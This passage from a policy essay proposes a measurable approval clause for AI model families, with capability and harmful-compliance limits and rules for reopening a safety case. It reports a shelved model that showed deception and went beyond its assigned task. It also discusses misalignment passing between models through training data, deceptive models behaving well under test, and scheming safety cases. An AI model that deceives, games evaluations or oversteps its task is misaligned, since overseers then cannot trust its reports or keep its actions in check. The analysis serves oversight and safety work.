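Stopping is least disruptive before release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had shown what the company viewed as high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond its assigned task without checking back for directions.

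The second fault matters particularly in this model. People expected GPT-6.1 Astra to handle tasks without human help much better than its predecessor (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). When a model works alone, nobody is there to notice that it has gone too far.

OpenAI gave up a launch, which is a real setback for a company in a close race. But no customer had built anything on the new model, and users still had a recent version because GPT-6 Astra had come out earlier the same month. If OpenAI had discovered the deception in November, it would have had to take the model away from people who were using it.

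If a developer holds back one checkpoint under a family approval, it should also run the tests that checkpoint failed on the version already in use. For example, if GPT-6.1 is held back and shares much of its training with GPT-6, the older model might have a milder form of the same fault. If the older model does worse than it did in its original assessment, the developer should reopen the case for the rest of the family too.

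A company can also still use a shelved model internally. Jain said OpenAI wants development to be safe inside the company as well as when it ships to users. An approval should state whether staff may keep running a shelved model, with what access, and whether they may use it to train other models.

### When going back does not help

Returning to an older version doesn't work once people have downloaded the parameters, because the developer can't recall the copies. The developer can warn users and publish a corrected version, but anyone can retrain a copy to weaken its safeguards, and those who want the dangerous version have the least reason to install the correction. The remaining defences come from others, such as companies that sell synthetic DNA and can screen their orders.

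Withdrawal is also incomplete if the model has helped to train its successors. Developers use models to write training examples, grade other models' answers and write code for experiments. Suppose model A wrote some of the examples used to train model B, and B graded the answers used to train model C. If the developer later finds that A is deceptive, switching A off does not remove what B and C may have learned from it.

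In the experiment with number sequences, a misaligned model passed on its bad behaviour to another model through apparently meaningless data. The effect appeared when the two models started from the same base model or closely matched ones, as models in a family often do.

The developer needs a record of which models contributed to which others, and how. When a case is reopened for one model, the developer can use the record to identify which descendants to freeze and test. The cautious remedy is to go back to a checkpoint from before the suspect data and train again without it. That could be very expensive for a large model, so developers will prefer to test the descendants and keep them if they pass. Testing is defensible for faults that tests find easily, but much weaker for deception, since a deceptive model may behave well whenever it detects signs of a test.

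New information can also undermine the safety argument for the older version. A better elicitation method may show that last year's model already had the capability that worries people in this year's. A new jailbreak may work on both. The older version can even be the worse choice if the update the developer wants to undo also fixed a security flaw. "The last covered version" should therefore mean the latest version whose safety argument still holds given the new information, which may be several releases back.

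Sometimes the developer will have no safe version to go back to for a particular use. If every model in the family can get past the filter that the biology case relies on, the developer would have to stop offering the assistant for biology until it has a better filter, even if the models remain safe enough for everything else.

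## A worked example: one approval and a year of updates

Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The case extended this argument to "immediate successors" within four months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticises this boundary as informal and not tied to measurable criteria. The outside reviewers also pointed out that Google DeepMind would spend those months building some of the abilities whose absence the case relied on, because a model that understands its own situation is a more useful product.

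The clause below is a hypothetical example of a measurable boundary. Alderbrook, the developer of the biology assistant in the earlier examples, is also hypothetical.

1. The approval covers further post-training of the reference model, with the tools, users and output filter listed in the safety case. It ends after twelve months or 20 tested updates, whichever comes first.
2. No update may score more than 3 points above the reference model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An outside tester scores both models at the same time.
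3. The 95% upper bound on each update's rate of harmful compliance must be below 1 in 10,000. Alderbrook chooses the number of trials before testing starts.
4. An update that breaks either limit stays unreleased and reopens the case. The case also reopens if new information undermines one of its claims, if Alderbrook or a named public body recognises a new threat, or if Alderbrook changes anything else the case relies on.
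5. A complete monitoring report is due on the first of each month. If it has not arrived after five working days, Alderbrook may release no more updates until it does.
6. Alderbrook's safety officer, an embedded evaluator or the regulator can each reopen the case. Only an outside reviewer, whom the regulator appoints, can close it.
7. Alderbrook may not release an update that relies on a reopened part of the case, unless the update only strengthens a safeguard. The version in use continues unless the reviewer restricts it. If the doubt concerns that version and the reviewer has not closed the case within 30 days, Alderbrook must withdraw it.

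### Reasons for the numbers

Post-training is the training that turns a raw text-predicting model into an assistant. Limiting the family to post-training keeps the evidence about the original training run relevant, but capability can still change. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the raw model predicts text, does not depend on later reinforcement learning, which can add a lot of capability. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index. With version 3.5 as the reference model, version 3.6 would have been exactly at Alderbrook's limit and version 3.7 7 points past it.

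The public index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a person would take, that a model completes about half the time. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of that time horizon. If the relationship still holds, a 3-point gain would correspond to an increase of about half, say from ten hours to fifteen.

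A much smaller limit would mostly detect noise, because Epoch AI's score of 157.7 for Claude Opus 4.8 has a 90% interval from 155.6 to 159.8. But real updates can also stay within 3 points. Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 scored 155.0, 155.9 and 157.7, a rise of at most 2.75 points from the first model. Version numbers don't reliably show how much a score will change. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 166 in October, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported there that Fable 5.2 scored 174 a few weeks later.

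The outside tester has to score both models together because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive, which can move an unchanged model's score. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists Fable 5.1 at 164 points instead of 166. A shift of that size would use up two-thirds of Alderbrook's allowance. The tester should also be independent because Alderbrook would gain from a low score under this clause, whereas developers usually want high ones.

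One overall score can hide a jump in a single subject. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra 166 points overall, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. General capability is also only loosely linked to biological weapons, so Alderbrook's safety case would still need separate tests for biology and hacking. The 3-point limit is a general check for changes that those tests might miss.

A twelve-month limit suits a developer that makes small improvements to one model while training the next. The best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and a developer keeping up with them would use up the 3-point allowance in about 11 weeks. The time limit would hardly matter in that case, but it would still constrain a family that improves slowly.

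The cap of 20 updates allows a busy release schedule, though Alderbrook would have to bundle very small changes together. Epoch AI's data include 20 OpenAI models released between 5 August 2025 and 9 July 2026, counting smaller versions, and 11 Anthropic models over roughly the same period. The cap counts every tested update, including those that fail, because each test is another chance for a bad update to pass by luck.

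In a test of 30,000 trials that allows no failures, an update exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing, and one at twice the limit has a 0.25% chance. The clause therefore protects well against updates clearly over the limit and less well against borderline ones.

The limit of 1 in 10,000 also keeps harmful answers few enough for staff to investigate each one. If users send 50,000 dangerous requests a month, a model just inside the limit answers about five. Showing that an update meets a limit ten times stricter would take 300,000 trials without a harmful answer. Five answers about biological weapons could be far too many, so the safety case still requires that skilled testers fail to defeat the filter in 500 hours.

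With 20 updates a year, Alderbrook would release one about every 18 days. Only one or two updates usually come out between monthly reports, whereas about five would come out between quarterly reports.

The reviewer needs full access and the freedom to publish. When METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. Alderbrook's approval should guarantee its reviewer at least these two rights.

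The 30 days match the time that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives outside reviewers to comment on a Risk Report. The 30 days also look achievable. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case took six people one day a week for three months, or about 78 days of work. The same team could have finished in under three weeks working full time, though a reviewer who has to wait for new tests would take longer.

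### Reopening one part or the whole case

Seventy-eight working days is a long time to spend on every surprise, so the reviewer should reassess only part of the safety case where possible. Lee and colleagues propose building a safety case from modules that a developer can update independently, as long as each one remains traceable to the overall claim. The structure of Anthropic's August Risk Report would allow this. For example, a new product for customers might affect the report's claim that harm from customers' use is less likely than harm from use inside the company, without affecting its claims about training.

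Other claims support nearly all the rest of the safety case. For example, the Anthropic report claims that its threat modelling is sufficient. If it isn't, the company may have tested for the wrong dangers throughout.

The reviewer could start with the failed evidence or assumption and trace every claim that depends on it. If only one part of the case is affected, the reviewer reassesses that part and checks that the overall conclusion still follows. The reviewer should reopen the whole case if the reference model's own assessment is in doubt, Alderbrook wants a new reference model, or the reviewer can't tell how much of the case is affected. Alderbrook will usually prefer the narrowest description of the problem, so the reviewer should decide how much to reopen.

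### Six cases

Suppose that each of these events happens separately, with nothing else wrong.

| Event | Condition that applies | What stops | What the reviewer reassesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three updates add 1.2 points each | Capability limit | The third update | Nothing if Alderbrook abandons the update; otherwise the whole case |
| A test finds 2 harmful answers in 30,000 trials | Harmful-compliance limit | New updates | The part on refusals and the filter |
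| The same parameters get a computer-use tool | Change to the listed tools | Launch of the tool | The whole case for the version with the tool; nothing for the version without it |
| An outsider draws out a capability that Alderbrook's tests missed | New information | New updates, and uses that the capability makes dangerous | The whole case |
| Alderbrook recognises a new threat | New threat | New updates, and requests related to the threat | A new part, and any existing claims that the threat affects |
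| A monitoring report does not arrive | Monitoring | New updates | Nothing if complete, normal data arrive soon; otherwise the part on monitoring |

The three updates score 1.2, 2.4 and 3.6 points above the reference model. If Alderbrook compared each update only with its predecessor, each gain would be 1.2 points and all three would pass.

The clause uses the measured score so that nobody has to argue about each result. Alderbrook could fairly object that, given the margin of error, the true gain from the third update might be below 3 points. But the second update passed at 2.4, and its true gain might equally be above 3. Alderbrook can keep the second update in use and try a different third one. If it wants the extra capability, it needs a new reference model, which requires a full assessment.

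**Two failures in 30,000 trials.** The observed rate is about 0.67 in 10,000, which is below the limit. The limit applies to the upper bound, however, and two failures raise that from about 3/*n* to about 6.3/*n*. (A model that would produce 6.3 failures on average still has about a 5% chance of producing two or fewer.) The bound is therefore:

6.3 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 2.1 in 10,000

With only two failures, Alderbrook would have needed about 63,000 trials to meet the limit:

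6.3 ÷ 0.0001 = 63,000

It can't just run another 33,000 trials and add them to the total, because it chose that number after seeing the result. It could run a new test of 63,000 trials. But if the model's true failure rate is the 0.67 in 10,000 that the earlier test found, the chance of two or fewer failures is only about 21%. Finding and fixing the weakness would be a better use of the time.

Staff should read both harmful answers and try the same requests on the version in use. If that version answers them too, the reviewer may need to restrict it. After a repair, staff should test it with new requests. The evidence about Alderbrook's training process is unaffected, so only the part of the safety case on refusals and the filter needs to be reopened.

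One update adds a computer-use tool, which lets the model read a screen, click and type. Since the parameters are the same, Alderbrook could repeat its old tests without the tool and get the same scores. Those scores would be weak evidence about the new product's safety, because the assistant could now type dangerous instructions into an email or a web form, which the output filter doesn't check.

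*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a similar gap. The reviewers divided the system that employees would use into eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people in charge, but Google DeepMind tested only the language model. A model can also learn about its situation through tools and memory while it works, so one that seemed unaware in a short test may not remain unaware.

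Not every new tool needs a full reassessment. In *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical systems, minor changes may need only targeted retests, while changes to a machine's core behaviour or physical authority may need a new evaluation of the system. A calculator would be a minor change for Alderbrook's assistant. General control of a computer affects nearly every claim about what the assistant can reach, so the version with that control needs a full case, although it can reuse the evidence about training. The chat version hasn't changed, so its updates can continue.

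Suppose a university team publishes a prompting method that raises the reference model's score on a virology test by 20 percentage points, revealing a capability that the earlier tests missed. The method works equally well on the latest update, so the gap between the two models stays the same and may not exceed the 3-point limit. The approval needs the separate condition on new information for cases like this.

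Developers have missed things this way. In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting a model answer several times and keeping the best answer. The company thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

If Alderbrook's safety case relied on the model being bad at virology, the original assessment was wrong, as was every comparison based on it, and the whole case must be reopened. Going back to an older version would not help, so Alderbrook should limit detailed virology questions to laboratories it has checked. If the method had revealed skill at chess instead, a short check would be enough to close the matter.

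Anthropic has extended its cyber safeguards to cover new or improved ways of breaking widely used cryptography, the codes that protect messages and payments (Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis*). Suppose Alderbrook adds the same threat to its framework, but its safety case doesn't cover it. The evidence that the filter blocks biology questions is still good, but the case has no evidence about cryptography.

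The reviewer can reassess this separately, but should check whether it is connected to the rest of the case. For example, if Alderbrook protects its monitoring logs with encryption, a model that could break the encryption might be able to alter the logs.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Google DeepMind had committed to updating its list of risk areas at least once a year, but had not described how a new risk found after release would lead to further analysis. It recommends that such a discovery should trigger new threat modelling, which might mean updating several or all of the risk models.

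Alderbrook's September report has not arrived by the end of the fifth working day, so its next update has to wait. If the report arrives two days later and the figures are complete and normal, releases can resume without a reassessment.

Losing three weeks of logs would be more serious. Nobody can recreate them, so the reviewer would have to decide whether the monitoring still supports the safety argument and look again at any update released during the gap. Until that review is done, Alderbrook could limit use of the assistant to what its staff can check directly.

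### Moving the capability limit

A lower capability limit would catch more important changes but also produce more false alarms. Suppose the measured gap between an update and the reference model has normally distributed errors, with a 90% margin of error of plus or minus 2 points. In one year, Alderbrook tests 19 harmless updates, each truly 1 point above the reference model, and one major update, truly 5 points above.

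As in the earlier example, each false alarm takes up 100 staff days, and missing a real problem is as bad as losing 10,000. The last two columns give the total expected loss from false alarms and missed problems, in staff days.

| Limit | Expected false alarms | Chance of missing the major update | Cost if a 5-point jump always undermines the case | Cost if it does so one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
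| 2 points | 3.9 | 0.7% | 460 | 400 |
| 3 points | 1.0 | 5% | 600 | 150 |
| 4 points | 0.1 | 21% | 2,070 | 220 |

Of the three limits, 3 points gives the lowest total in staff days if one jump in ten undermines the safety case, but 2 points is better if every jump does. Nobody knows the proportion, and it probably differs between threats. If a missed problem could help somebody make a biological weapon, the harm would be equivalent to far more than 10,000 staff days, and the lower limit would be easier to justify despite about four false alarms a year.

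Better measurement would help more than moving the limit. If the margin of error fell to plus or minus 1 point, a 3-point limit would wrongly stop each harmless update about 0.05% of the time and miss the major update equally rarely. Halving the margin usually takes about four times as much independent test data. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's newer statistical method, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. Alderbrook could use it to estimate its margin of error before agreeing to a limit.
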